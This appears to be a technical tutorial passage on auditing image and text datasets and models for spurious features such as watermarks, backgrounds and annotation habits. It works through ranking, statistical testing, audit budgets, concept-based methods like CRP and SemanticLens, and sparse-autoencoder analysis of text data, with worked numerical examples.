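The outlier detector's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen marked picture as more unusual than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The outlier detector scored 1.0 on the backdoor and about 0.5 on the ordinary artefact.

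A backdoored image, such as a frog with a patch that is labelled as an aeroplane, is easy to find because it would be an outlier in its class even without the patch. A real aeroplane with a patch is still a typical aeroplane, and when a quarter of the class has the patch, the patch is hardly unusual either. Ranking images by how unusual they look for their class would therefore put planted triggers at the top and leave natural artefacts scattered through the list, so a clean result from a backdoor detector is no evidence that a dataset is free of stamps and watermarks.

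### Ranking the clusters within a class

Once a class is selected for inspection, the auditor has to decide which of its clusters to examine first. Anders and colleagues leave out each cluster in turn and measure how separable the remaining ones are. If the separability score drops sharply without a cluster, that cluster accounted for most of the separation and is ranked first.

An invented class has nine heatmaps in three equally tight clusters. The example uses one clustering instead of an average over several to keep the arithmetic short.

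| Heatmaps included | S_b/S_w |
|---|---|
| All: {0, 1, 2}, {4, 5, 6} and {20, 21, 22} | 112 |
| Without {0, 1, 2} | 96 |
| Without {4, 5, 6} | 150 |
| Without {20, 21, 22} | 6 |

The cluster around 21 clearly ranks first. The middle cluster ranks last because it partly fills the gap between the other two, so leaving it out raises the score. The auditor would therefore see an artefact in the middle cluster last.

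For the swimming trunks class, which had 32 clusters, the suspicious cluster ranked third, behind two that stood out more. An auditor following the ranking would reach it on the third cluster, compared with the 16th or 17th on average in random order. But an auditor who read only the top-ranked cluster would have missed the problem.

A class can split into separable clusters even when the model uses only legitimate evidence. For example, a model may recognise a laptop by its keyboard when the lid is open and by its outline when the lid is shut. Both strategies are fine, but they produce very different heatmaps. The distance between heatmaps measures how different two strategies are, not whether their evidence is legitimate. Reading several clusters per class is therefore useful, even when the first one has an innocent explanation.

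Ranking by τ also doesn't account for how much an artefact affects the model's accuracy. The watermark in the garbage truck images is a real artefact, but Anders and colleagues found that it barely changed accuracy. A team with limited time would want to see more damaging artefacts first, and it needs a criterion other than τ to rank them that way.

### Coverage, precision and odds ratio

After reading a cluster, an auditor can usually put the suspicious feature into words, such as "grey text in the lower left corner". This makes it possible to count how often the feature occurs in the dataset. Three common measures come from these counts:

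- Coverage is the share of the class's examples that have the cue.
- Precision is the share of the examples with the cue that belong to the class.
- The odds ratio is the odds of the class among examples with the cue, divided by its odds among examples without it.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images in the class and 9,000 outside it. Cue A, say a small logo, appears in 200 images of the class and 10 others. Cue B, say a plain white background, appears in 600 images of the class and 3,000 others.

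| Measure | Cue A | Cue B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 200/1,000 = 20% | 600/1,000 = 60% |
| Precision | 200/210 = 95% | 600/3,600 = 17% |
| Odds ratio | (200 × 8,990)/(800 × 10) ≈ 225 | (600 × 6,000)/(400 × 3,000) = 3 |
| Fall in class probability when the cue is removed | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Coverage × fall | 0.01 | 0.18 |

Cue A, the logo, ranks far above the white background by either precision or odds ratio. The logo predicts the label almost perfectly, while a white background raises the chance of the class only from 10% to 17%. Most people who looked at the counts would inspect cue A first.

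Computing the last two rows requires the model as well as the data. Suppose that removing the logo from images that contain it lowers the model's probability for the class by 0.05 on average, and that replacing the white background lowers it by 0.30. Multiplying each fall by the cue's coverage gives the expected effect, the average fall over all images of the class if the cue were removed. This is 0.01 for A and 0.18 for B, so the order reverses. The model relies more on the weaker cue, perhaps because a background is easier to detect than a small logo.

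Something similar happens with real data. Ravuru and Srivastava ranked cues in the MNLI sentence pairs by an equal mix of log odds ratio, coverage and precision. The top-ranked cue had the highest odds ratio they report (10.0) but covered 1% of its class, and it failed their test for model reliance with both BERT and RoBERTa. Simple word overlap had the largest effect of all, with an odds ratio of 3.5 and a coverage of 88.5%.

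The expected effect calculated here covers only images of the class. White backgrounds also appear in 3,000 images outside the class, a third of the total, where the model's reliance on them produces false alarms instead of correct answers. The logo appears in ten images outside the class. If the probability shifts by the same amounts outside the class, the average effect there is 0.10 for B and less than 0.0001 for A. A team that knows how often each cue will occur in deployment should use those frequencies instead of the training data's.

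Ranking the features in a class by expected effect often puts the object itself first, since removing the horse from a horse picture will usually change the prediction more than removing anything else. A person still has to exclude the legitimate cues. It is also hard to separate the effects of cues that occur together. If an edit that removes the logo also removes the white strip behind it, both will seem to matter.

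### Cheaper stand-ins for the effect

Measuring an effect properly requires edited inputs for each cue, which is too much work for thousands of clusters. Several methods use only the existing images instead.

*SpurLens* (2025) ranks cues for models that accept both images and text. An object detector scores every picture for the presence of a candidate object. The software sorts the pictures by that score and compares how well the model recognises the target object with and without the candidate. The candidate with the largest gap ranks first. This requires no image editing, but it compares different pictures, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between them.

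Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, use a stricter criterion, which is whether the feature alone is enough to make an ImageNet classifier predict the class. A bird feeder is fully visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, and classifiers predict "hummingbird" for images of feeders without hummingbirds, including images of bees on a feeder. Such a feature may barely reduce test accuracy, so this criterion can rank it high where a ranking by accuracy would place it low. The criterion also misses weaker cues, such as the padding around the aeroplanes, which shifted a prediction slightly without deciding it.

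A more recent method starts from the model's mistakes. *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks error slices, which are groups of similar inputs that a model gets wrong, and gives priority to slices with consistent mistakes. If p_l is the share of the slice's predictions that go to class l, out of L classes, the consistency is

1 − (−Σ_l p_l log p_l) / log L

This is 1 when every mistake goes to the same wrong class and 0 when the mistakes are spread evenly over all classes. With ten classes and mistakes split equally between two of them, it is about 0.70. Slices also rank higher when their members lie close together in the model's internal representation. To keep tiny slices from filling the top of the ranking, the score includes a factor of 1 − exp(−N/s), where N is the slice's effective size and s is a constant. With s set to 20, a slice of 5 images gets a factor of 0.22 and a slice of 100 gets 0.99.

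An error-based ranking can miss artefacts that heatmaps would show. The model mostly answers correctly on test images that contain the artefact, so an error slice would consist mainly of images without it, and the auditor would have to work out what they lack.

### Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor who counts thousands of cues will find some strong associations by luck. *Competency Problems* (2021) tests every word in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with three equally common labels. If a word had no association with the labels, about a third of its occurrences should fall under each. For a word that occurs n times, with a share p̂ under one label, the standard test statistic is

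z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/n)

The vocabulary has 28,000 words, so testing each at a significance level of 0.01 would flag about 280 of them even if no word had any association. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00000036, so z must exceed roughly 5.

Ranking by precision can also favour rare words that don't pass the test over common words that do. Suppose one word occurs 10 times, 8 of them under one label, and another occurs 1,000 times, 420 of them under one label. Precision ranks the rare word first, at 80% against 42%, but its z of 3.1 is too low to pass, while the common word passes with a z of 5.8. Using the test, *Competency Problems* found many more suspicious words than a ranking by precision would suggest.

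The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, which is often stricter than an audit needs because a person will check every candidate anyway. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cues. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times α/m, and keeps everything up to that point. For example, if α = 0.05 and five cues have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.60, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure keeps the first three cues. Bonferroni applies a limit of 0.01 to all five and keeps only the first. Ravuru and Srivastava use Benjamini–Hochberg and then retest the surviving cues on held-out data.

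That second test matters even more for clusters. Clustering groups the heatmaps so that the groups differ, so a test on the same heatmaps will find differences even if they all come from one continuous distribution. A fairer check is to write down the feature that seems to define the cluster and count how often it appears in images that weren't used for clustering.

Statistical significance is still a poor way to rank cues, because in a large enough dataset even a minute association passes any threshold, and so does every legitimate cue. It is best used to drop cues that could be flukes before ranking the rest by effect.

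### Setting a budget and reporting what nobody read

The search by Neuhaus and colleagues is one of the few for which the amount of human inspection is documented. For each class, they found the 2,048 directions along which the network's internal features vary across the class's training images. They took the 128 directions with the most variation and, for each, generated a picture that brings it out strongly. They then kept the ten directions whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. A researcher looked at each of the ten together with five training images and their heatmaps.

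Reviewing one class took about 45 seconds, and reviewing all 1,000 took about 13 hours. That is under five seconds per direction, which is possible only because the display puts everything the reader needs side by side. The first reader flagged 337 directions, and a second reader kept 322 of them, in 233 classes. Because the second reader saw only the flagged directions, this check removed false alarms but could not recover any directions the first reader had missed.

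Inspecting the ten highest-ranked candidates in each class ensures that no class is skipped. With a single ranking across the whole dataset, reviewers concentrate on the highest scores but may miss entire classes. The fixed quota seems better for a first audit, when nobody yet knows how well the score works on the data. However, in classes with several artefacts, reviewers won't see candidates ranked below tenth, however bad they are.

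Whatever ranking auditors use, they should spend some of their time on randomly chosen items that they would otherwise skip. Suppose a team has 40 hours and needs two minutes per cluster, so it can read 1,200 of 32,000 clusters. It reads the 1,000 with the highest rank and 200 random ones from the remaining 31,000. If 4 of the 200 look suspicious, the best estimate for the 30,800 unread clusters is 2%, or about 620. The 95% confidence interval is wide because the sample is small, and runs from roughly 170 to 1,550. Even if none of the 200 had looked suspicious, the unread clusters could still contain up to about 460 suspicious ones at the same level of confidence. These figures assume that the reader recognises an artefact on sight.

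An audit report should state how many classes and clusters there were and how many someone inspected. It should also give the ranking score and its settings, the time spent per item and the inspectors' expertise, and report findings from the top of the ranking separately from those in the random sample. Without these details, a reader may assume that a class with no reported artefact is clean. *SpurLens* notes that an earlier search with human supervision had found no spurious cue in nearly two-thirds of ImageNet's classes. Neuhaus and colleagues found none in 767 of the 1,000 classes. Both figures depend on which features the search showed to people and how many they had time to inspect.

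## Finding artefacts through the concepts an image model has learned

Because SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, it can miss a watermark that appears in a different place in each photograph. It can also miss artefacts that have no position, such as blur, lighting and compression.

Models can still use such features. In *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues recompressed ImageNet's training images so that each class tended to have its own JPEG settings. When class and settings were strongly linked, the trained network did worse on ordinary test images and better on test images with the same link. Compression leaves traces on the object as well as the background, so a heatmap of this network could highlight the object and give no sign of the problem.

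Heatmaps also show only where the evidence is, not what it is. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a woodpecker whose head is highlighted in the heatmap. The network may be using the colour of the red stripe, its shape, or the eye next to it.

The inner layers of a network can help with both problems. A convolutional layer often has several hundred channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern wherever it occurs. Adding up each channel's relevance over all positions gives a list of numbers that describes the image, one per channel. If two photographs have the same watermark in opposite corners, their heatmaps may not overlap, but the same channels will have high relevance in both.

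### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector is a direction in a layer's activations that separates examples with some property from examples without it. To get one for watermarks, an auditor collects pictures with and without watermarks, records the layer's activations for each, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, has length 1, and points towards the watermarked pictures.

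A good separation shows that the layer encodes watermarks, but the model may not use them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) therefore also measures how the class score responds to a small step along v. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for image x, and let h turn them into the score for the class. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) writes the sensitivity as

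S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score (from "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one image is (2, −1), S(x) is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so this image counts towards the score. Only the sign of S(x) affects the score, so a score of 90% can reflect a strong effect or a tiny one. The choice of example pictures also affects v. If all the watermarked ones are studio photographs, v may partly point towards studio lighting.

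The method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* suits testing for a suspected artefact but not discovering new ones, because someone has to name the concept first. The paper left automatic discovery to future work. Discovery methods start from the units a network already has, and a person names them afterwards.

### Concept Relevance Propagation

Achtibat and colleagues extended layer-wise relevance propagation so that it can explain one channel at a time. Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), takes a trained network, an image and a class output. It sends relevance back from the output as usual, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance of the selected channels:

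R_(i←j) = (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · δ_j · R_j

Here δ_j is 1 if neuron j belongs to a selected channel and 0 otherwise. Suppose a "dog" output of 10 splits at this layer into 6 for a fur channel, 3 for an eye channel and 1 for a lettering channel. Selecting the lettering channel gives a heatmap that sums to 1 and shows only where the lettering is. In the ordinary heatmap, the fur would probably make the lettering hard to see.

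To find out what a channel represents, the auditor looks at the images in which it was most relevant to the output. The usual practice is to look at the images that activate it most, but a channel can be active without affecting the output. For one group of channels in an ImageNet network, the most activating images suggested white strokes in general, while the most relevant images showed that the network used these channels for written characters.

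The researchers had found these channels by examining a single picture of a safe, whose heatmap highlighted a band across the middle where there was a watermark. Switching off the 20 most relevant channels in that band one after another showed that the watermark supported the prediction but did not determine it. The researchers then searched for other classes in which one of these channels, number 361, was highly relevant. Pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, some of them hard to see with the naked eye.

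CRP takes little compute, since each explanation needs only about one backward pass. People still have to choose where to start and examine the example images for each channel. In the watermark case, a person had to notice one odd heatmap before the search could begin.

### Prototypes of a class

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, removed the need for that lucky start. They compute a vector ν for every training image of a class, with one relevance score per channel, and fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to these vectors:

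p(ν) = Σ_i λ_i N(μ_i, Σ_i)

The weights λ_i add up to 1. Each Gaussian represents one typical way the model recognises the class, and the training image closest to its mean μ_i serves as the prototype that a person inspects. This resembles running SpRAy on an inner layer, but the mixture also gives a likelihood for any new image. The difference ν − μ_i shows which concepts the model used more or less than usual. For one flamingo image, for example, the model relied more on the water and less on the red colour than it did for the prototype.

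The prototypes for ImageNet revealed cats in cartons, dogs with tennis balls, and lynxes behind fences. They also revealed wrong labels, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat". The network had also learned "blur" concepts from low-resolution pictures and used them to recognise milk cans and ties, among other things. Blur has no specific location in an image, so clustering heatmaps would probably have missed it.

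These examples don't show how many artefacts the method misses. The auditor also has to choose the number of Gaussians. With too few, a small group of marked images may merge into a larger one.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) groups channels as well as images, comparing channels by how similar their relevance scores are across images. For pacemakers in medical images, grouping the images produced an outlying cluster, and grouping the channels produced a set of concepts focused on the device. When the two analyses agree, an auditor has more reason to follow up a candidate artefact, although both depend on the same relevance scores.

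### Class-wise components in ImageNet

*Salient ImageNet* (2021), an early large search for spurious features in ImageNet, used paid online workers to label what a network's neurons respond to. For each class, it examined the five neurons that contributed most on average. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, it found 630 spurious features in 357 classes but missed the bird feeders in hummingbird pictures. Neurons with a high average contribution tend to respond to what is typical of the class, and several may respond to the same thing.

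Neuhaus and colleagues looked for variation within a class instead. Let φ(x) be the 2,048 features in the network's last hidden layer and w the weights that connect them to the class. Multiplying the two entry by entry gives a vector ψ(x) of contributions. Its entries, plus a constant b, add up to the class score. The researchers subtract the class average ψ̄ and compute the principal components v_l, the directions along which the contributions vary. The effect of component l on the score is

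α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (v_l · (ψ(x) − ψ̄))

and the α_l add up to the difference between the image's score and the class average. Suppose there are only two features, with average contributions of 4 and 2, and a picture with a feeder has contributions of 4 and 5. The deviation is (0, 3). If one component is (0, 1), its α is 3, and the score rises from 6 to 9 (leaving out b). The method therefore measures both how the pictures differ and how much the difference affects the prediction.

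It also misses any feature that contributes equally in every image of a class, because such a feature is part of ψ̄, produces no component, and would add nothing to the separability score τ either.

To show what a component represents, the software starts from a plain grey image and changes it to increase α_l. The network must be trained to resist tiny misleading changes to its input, because an ordinary network produces meaningless noise. The reader marked a component as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object, five training images consistently showed the same thing, and their heatmaps highlighted it. Besides the feeders, the 322 features found this way include graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus for koalas and water jets for fireboats.

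The researchers then checked whether other models had learned the same features. For each of 100 features, they collected 75 real photographs showing the feature without the class object. They measured how well a model's class probability separated these from pictures of the class. The network used for the search had an average AUC of 0.63. The best of the listed models trained only on standard ImageNet reached 0.88, and a model first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with many more classes, reached 0.92. So a search with one network can find problems that affect many others. But the photographs had already misled at least two of four classifiers, so these scores exaggerate how often a feeder or graffiti causes an error.

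### Searching a network by text

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets users search a network's neurons with a written query. For each neuron, SemanticLens takes about 30 images that activate it strongly and crops them to the relevant part. It passes the crops through a version of CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as vectors in the same space, with a picture close to its description. The average of the crops' vectors, ϑ, represents the neuron.

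A query such as "watermark" becomes a vector q in the same space. The match score is s(q, ϑ) − s(e, ϑ), where s is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and e represents an empty description. For a full audit of a class, the auditor writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts. The software finds each neuron's best match in each list and uses CRP to compute how relevant the neuron is to the class.

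In an ImageNet network, the neurons relevant to the class "ox" included ones for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks. None of these neurons had matched the researchers' original list of concepts, and the researchers identified them by looking at the example images. SemanticLens had narrowed down what they had to inspect, but a person still had to recognise what the neurons represented. An auditor who relies on such lists and skips the unmatched neurons will miss the artefacts that nobody expected.

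The researchers then generated pictures without an ox that contained a person, a palm tree, a cart or all three. Each feature looked nearly harmless on its own, because the "ox" score still separated these pictures from real ox pictures with an AUC above 0.98. With all three together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and the network ranked "ox" among its top five answers for more than half of the pictures.

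They also examined 26 other ImageNet classes and found relevant spurious or background concepts in every one, such as snow for shovels and a child for screwdrivers. To study a network that detects melanoma, they used a version of CLIP trained on skin images. The melanoma network used rulers, plasters and reddened skin as evidence, and the researchers linked 40 of the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer to artefacts. The search would be much less reliable in a field without a suitable CLIP model.

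### Models that combine images and text

A model that answers questions about pictures has no fixed list of classes to audit, so *SpurLens* audits one object at a time. GPT-4 proposes 32 cues, which are things that often appear with the object, and a filter removes unsuitable ones. An object detector then ranks the images for each remaining cue. *SpurLens* takes the 50 or 100 images at each end of the ranking and queries the model under test, in three wordings, about whether the object is in the picture.

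The results for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, use the cue with the largest gap for each object:

| Share of "yes" answers | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, object present | 88.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3.5, object present | 96.9% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, object absent | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5, object absent | 6.8% | 0.3% |

Keeping only the largest gap makes the effects look bigger than they are. With 100 images in each group and an accuracy of 90%, the largest of 32 independent gaps would average about 9 percentage points by chance. Filtering and overlap between cues reduce this figure, and the researchers report that their gaps are statistically significant against a random baseline. But measuring the gap for the chosen cue again on new images would give a fairer estimate.

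SpurLens needs almost no human labour. When people checked its detector, they agreed with it about whether the cue was present in 93% of cases on COCO and 90% on ImageNet. But the filter discards cues that are hard to detect, such as sunlight, so SpurLens misses many cues that have no clear location. It also misses anything that GPT-4 doesn't propose.

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) takes its candidates from the images instead. It audits models that rank images by how well the images match a query. One model captions every image, another extracts the things mentioned in the captions, and the software compares how often each thing occurs in the top-ranked images and in the whole collection. For the query "person", one ranking model over-represented Asian women by 18.7 percentage points and smiling people by 12.3. Of the 15 significant associations that could be checked on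 a second collection of faces, 14 had the same direction in both.

The captions contain mistakes, but these need not reverse a finding. If the captioner mentions a feature in a share a of the pictures that have it and a share b of those that don't, then on average

observed difference = (a − b) × true difference

With a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points appears as 12. The direction is right whenever a is greater than b. Both results assume that the captioner makes mistakes at the same rate in the top-ranked pictures as elsewhere, which may not be true if the captioner shares the ranking model's biases.

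### Sparse units and automatic flags

Single neurons are often hard to interpret, especially in vision transformers, so some recent work trains a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a few active units called latents. *BlueGlass* (2025) did this for an object detector and examined the 64 examples that activated each latent most strongly. It found a latent that responded to hands and interpreted this as a spurious correlation.

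Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to automate the judgement as well. They used a related technique that also learns how strongly latents in one layer feed those in later layers. Their software flags a concept as spurious if it feeds strongly into the main concept for a class but is rarely active at the same time. It flagged the graffiti on freight cars and the hummingbird feeders, both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found. The rule depends on artefacts being rare in the reference images. If most pictures of a class had a watermark, the watermark would count as a genuine feature of the class.

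Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use the model's mistakes instead. They split the activations for each class into about ten concepts. Then, for every misclassified image, they move the activations a step in the direction that reduces the error. For the waterbird class, for example, a concept is suspect if it tends to appear when the step corrects a waterbird the model missed and to disappear when the step corrects an image wrongly classified as a waterbird.

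On a waterbird benchmark with a planted link between bird type and background, the suspect concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, against 0.15 for the others. On face photographs in which blond hair was correlated with gender, the figures were only 0.16 and 0.12. The researchers think gender may be too abstract for their decomposition to capture. The method doesn't need labels for the artefact, but it needs enough errors to learn from.

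### Choosing a method

| Method | What the auditor supplies | Human labour | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept activation vectors | Examples with and without a named property | Collecting the examples | Anything nobody has named |
| Concept Relevance Propagation | An image or channel to start from | Reading examples for each channel | Concepts spread over many channels |
| Prototypes | Images of a class and a number of prototypes | Reading a few prototypes per class | Small groups inside a larger one |
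| Class-wise components | Images of a class and a robust network | About 45 seconds per class | Features equally present throughout a class |
| SemanticLens | Lists of concepts and a suitable CLIP model | Writing the lists and reading unmatched neurons | Neurons that respond to several things |
| SpurLens | A large and varied set of images | Almost none | Cues that an object detector cannot find |

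For a classifier with many classes, the class-wise components are a sensible starting point, because the effort they require is known and every class gets some attention. CRP can then show where else the network uses a suspicious channel. SemanticLens is more useful when the auditor has a good list of what the model should use, as dermatologists do for melanoma.

Any method that treats one neuron or channel as one concept can go wrong when a unit mixes an artefact with valid evidence. Channel 361 responds to watermarks in pictures of mops and whistles, but the network also uses it for a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. An auditor who looked only at the mop pictures would call it a watermark detector, and switching it off could make the network worse at recognising pumas. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest correcting such a channel only for the affected classes. Some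 neurons in *Salient ImageNet* likewise counted as valid for one class and spurious for another.

Text search also works less well for neurons that mix unrelated patterns. Suppose half of a neuron's example images show lettering and half show whiskers, and CLIP represents the two by perpendicular vectors of equal length. The average of these vectors has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each of them, and with five such patterns it would be 0.45. The neuron may then not match any description well enough to be noticed. Splitting the example images into clusters before averaging would avoid this, and SemanticLens already includes a score that uses such a split to identify mixed neurons.

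## Finding artefacts in text datasets and language-model training data

Explanations of text classifiers are easy to pool because a word such as "Spielberg" is the same wherever it appears in a text, whereas a stamp can sit in any corner of a picture. An auditor can add up each word's attributions over the whole corpus, but then has the harder task of deciding which of the influential words ought to have influence.

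### Adding up word attributions

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) automated both steps for classifiers built on BERT. They used attention scores as attributions. These are the weights BERT gives to the words of a text when it forms the summary vector that the classifier reads. They multiply each word's attention in a review by the probability of the model's predicted label, add a minus sign if that label is negative, and average the results over all of the word's occurrences. For example, if "Spielberg" has an attention of 0.2 in a review that the model rates positive with probability 0.9, and 0.1 in one that it rates negative with probability 0.8, the average is (0.18 − 0.08)/2 = 0.05.

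Rare words can get a high average by accident, so the final score includes a penalty:

Î_t = log I_t − λ / log(1 + c_t)

Here I_t is the average for word t divided by the sum of the averages for all words in the vocabulary, c_t is the number of times the word occurs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 8, the penalty is 5.8 for a word that occurs 3 times and 1.2 for one that occurs 1,000 times. Wang and colleagues describe the method as not very sensitive to λ, but the top 50 words at λ = 4 and λ = 10 overlapped by only 56%.

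The highest-scoring words include legitimate ones such as "terrific". To separate these from the spurious ones, the researchers ran the same model on a second dataset for the same task, rescaled the scores in each dataset to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted one set of scores from the other. A word like "great" should score high for both films and restaurants, so the difference should be small, while "Spielberg" should score high only for films, which makes the difference large.

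This comparison also flags legitimate words specific to one domain, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews. The last step therefore replaces each flagged word with synonyms and measures the change in the model's accuracy. If the model has learned what "delicious" means, replacing it with "tasty" should have little effect on accuracy. Replacing "bread" with "loaf" in a complaint about a bread container changed the prediction from negative to positive, so "bread" remained flagged. This test is rough because a replacement can make a sentence ungrammatical, which alone may change the prediction.

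For each word, three crowdworkers then judged whether it determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that they considered spurious after each step.

| Reviews | Attributions only | After comparing datasets | After swapping synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

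The kitchen list was full of brand names, which explains its high figures. For films, comparing datasets barely helped, and two-thirds of the final list was still legitimate vocabulary.

The researchers also tested the method on biographies of surgeons and physicians in which an earlier team had deliberately strengthened the link between gender and occupation. Six of the ten highest-ranked words were gendered, such as "she" and "mrs.", and the top 50 included 9 of the 12 words on a predefined list of gendered words.

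### When two datasets share the same habits

The comparison works only if a spurious word matters in one dataset and not in the other. That is a reasonable assumption for "Spielberg", but many artefacts in text come from the way annotators work, and annotators of different datasets often work in the same way. In the MNLI sentence pairs, "never" is much more common in contradictions. Suppose the writers of a second dataset had the same instructions and also found that adding "never" was the quickest way to contradict a sentence. The word would score high in both, the difference would be close to zero, and the method would class it as legitimate. The synonym test could not correct this, because it only covers words that the comparison has flagged.

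Using a second dataset from a very different source reduces this risk, but more of the ordinary vocabulary then differs too, so the list includes more ordinary words like "burgers". *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) instead compares one model before and after fine-tuning. It looks for words whose nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation have changed, because fine-tuning can move a spurious word close to legitimate ones.

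Both methods work word by word, which limits what they can find. For example, they would probably miss the house style in Verma's news collection, because it was spread over thousands of words. More recent work therefore describes texts by properties such as tone, format and topic.

### Turning a document into a list of properties

A sparse autoencoder can produce such descriptions from the activations of a language model. Let x be the model's activation vector at one token (a word or part of a word). The autoencoder computes a longer vector a, whose entries are the latents, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

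a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b so that x̂ is close to x while only a few latents are active at a time. The function σ sets most latents to zero. With this training, many latents come to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this to analyse whole datasets. They named each latent by giving a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not, and asking what the first ten had in common. They then described each document by each latent's highest activation over all the tokens. If the "dogs" latent has activations of 0, 5.1 and 0 on three tokens, its value for the document is 5.1. For most purposes they reduced this value to a yes or no. This gives every document a checklist of tens of thousands of properties,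 without anyone having to decide beforehand which ones to look for.

Their main autoencoder had 65,536 latents, of which 61,521 had descriptions. The company Goodfire had trained it on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B as the model processed a large collection of chat conversations.

### The model under audit or a separate reader

Jiang and colleagues used Llama as a reader, meaning a model that processes texts only so that its latents can describe them. They were not trying to explain Llama itself. The same reader can describe any dataset, including texts written by other models, and its latents can capture properties that a weaker model would miss. But these latents reveal only correlations in the data, and a model trained on that data may not rely on them.

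An auditor can also train an autoencoder on the model under audit. *SteerRM* (2026) does this for reward models, which score a language model's answers for use in training. It generates pairs of responses that differ in surface format or style, finds the autoencoder's latents that respond to the difference, and suppresses them while the reward model is running. If the scores change, this is direct evidence that the reward model was using format or style. The method can only find artefacts that the audited model has learned.

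*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) combines the two approaches. It first uses a model to estimate which training responses had a positive or negative influence on that model. It then describes what the responses in each group have in common by applying a sparse autoencoder to their embeddings (vectors that summarise a text).

If a dataset has no trained model yet, a reader is the only option. When a model exists, it seems best to use a reader to find candidate artefacts and then test them on the model, because the reader covers more and the test shows whether the model relies on them.

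### Comparing datasets by latent frequency

The simplest use of the checklist is to compare how often each latent is active in different datasets. For each latent, Jiang and colleagues compute the share of documents in which it is active on at least one token, and subtract the share in another dataset. If "asks a follow-up question" is active in 60% of one model's answers and 15% of another's, the difference is 45 percentage points. With several datasets, they subtract the highest share among the others. They relabel the 200 latents with the largest differences, using examples from the data being analysed, and a language model condenses the new labels into at most ten hypotheses. Another language model then checks every document for each hypothesised property.

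One test used film descriptions sorted by genre and answers rewritten in different tones. The autoencoder's top latents mostly matched the known difference, averaging 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones on a scale where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related. GPT-5, asked directly for the main difference, scored 0.90 and 0.78, so the autoencoder has no advantage when the contrast between two datasets is obvious.

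The autoencoder did better when the differences were subtle or there were many datasets. In comparisons of chat models, its hypotheses described larger verified differences on average than those of two methods that used only language models, and those methods needed two to eight times as many tokens. One finding was a data-quality problem. LLaVA-Next, which developers had fine-tuned from Vicuna-7B to handle images, inserted stray words such as "nobody" and "everybody" into its answers 8.6 percentage points more often than Vicuna did.

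An auditor looking for artefacts can run the same calculation on the two classes of a single dataset. In Verma's collection, latents for news-agency bylines would presumably rank near the top, along with some for the house style.

### Ranking pairs of latents

Much of the data used to train language models has no class labels, so there is nothing to compare. An artefact in such data is a link between two properties of the text, for example if all the French examples happen to contain emojis. Jiang and colleagues search for these links by ranking pairs of latents according to their normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If P(i) is the share of documents in which latent i is active and P(i, j) the share in which both i and j are, then

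NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] / (−log P(i, j))

The fraction inside the first logarithm compares how often the two latents occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Dividing by −log P(i, j) puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means independence and 1 means that neither latent ever occurs without the other. Here are three invented pairs in a collection of 1,000 documents:

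| Documents with i | Documents with j | Documents with both | Observed/expected | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 15 | 25 | 0.77 |
| 500 | 500 | 300 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

The first pair is the kind an auditor is looking for. The last pair gets a perfect score from a single document, so an auditor should require a minimum number of documents per pair before ranking.

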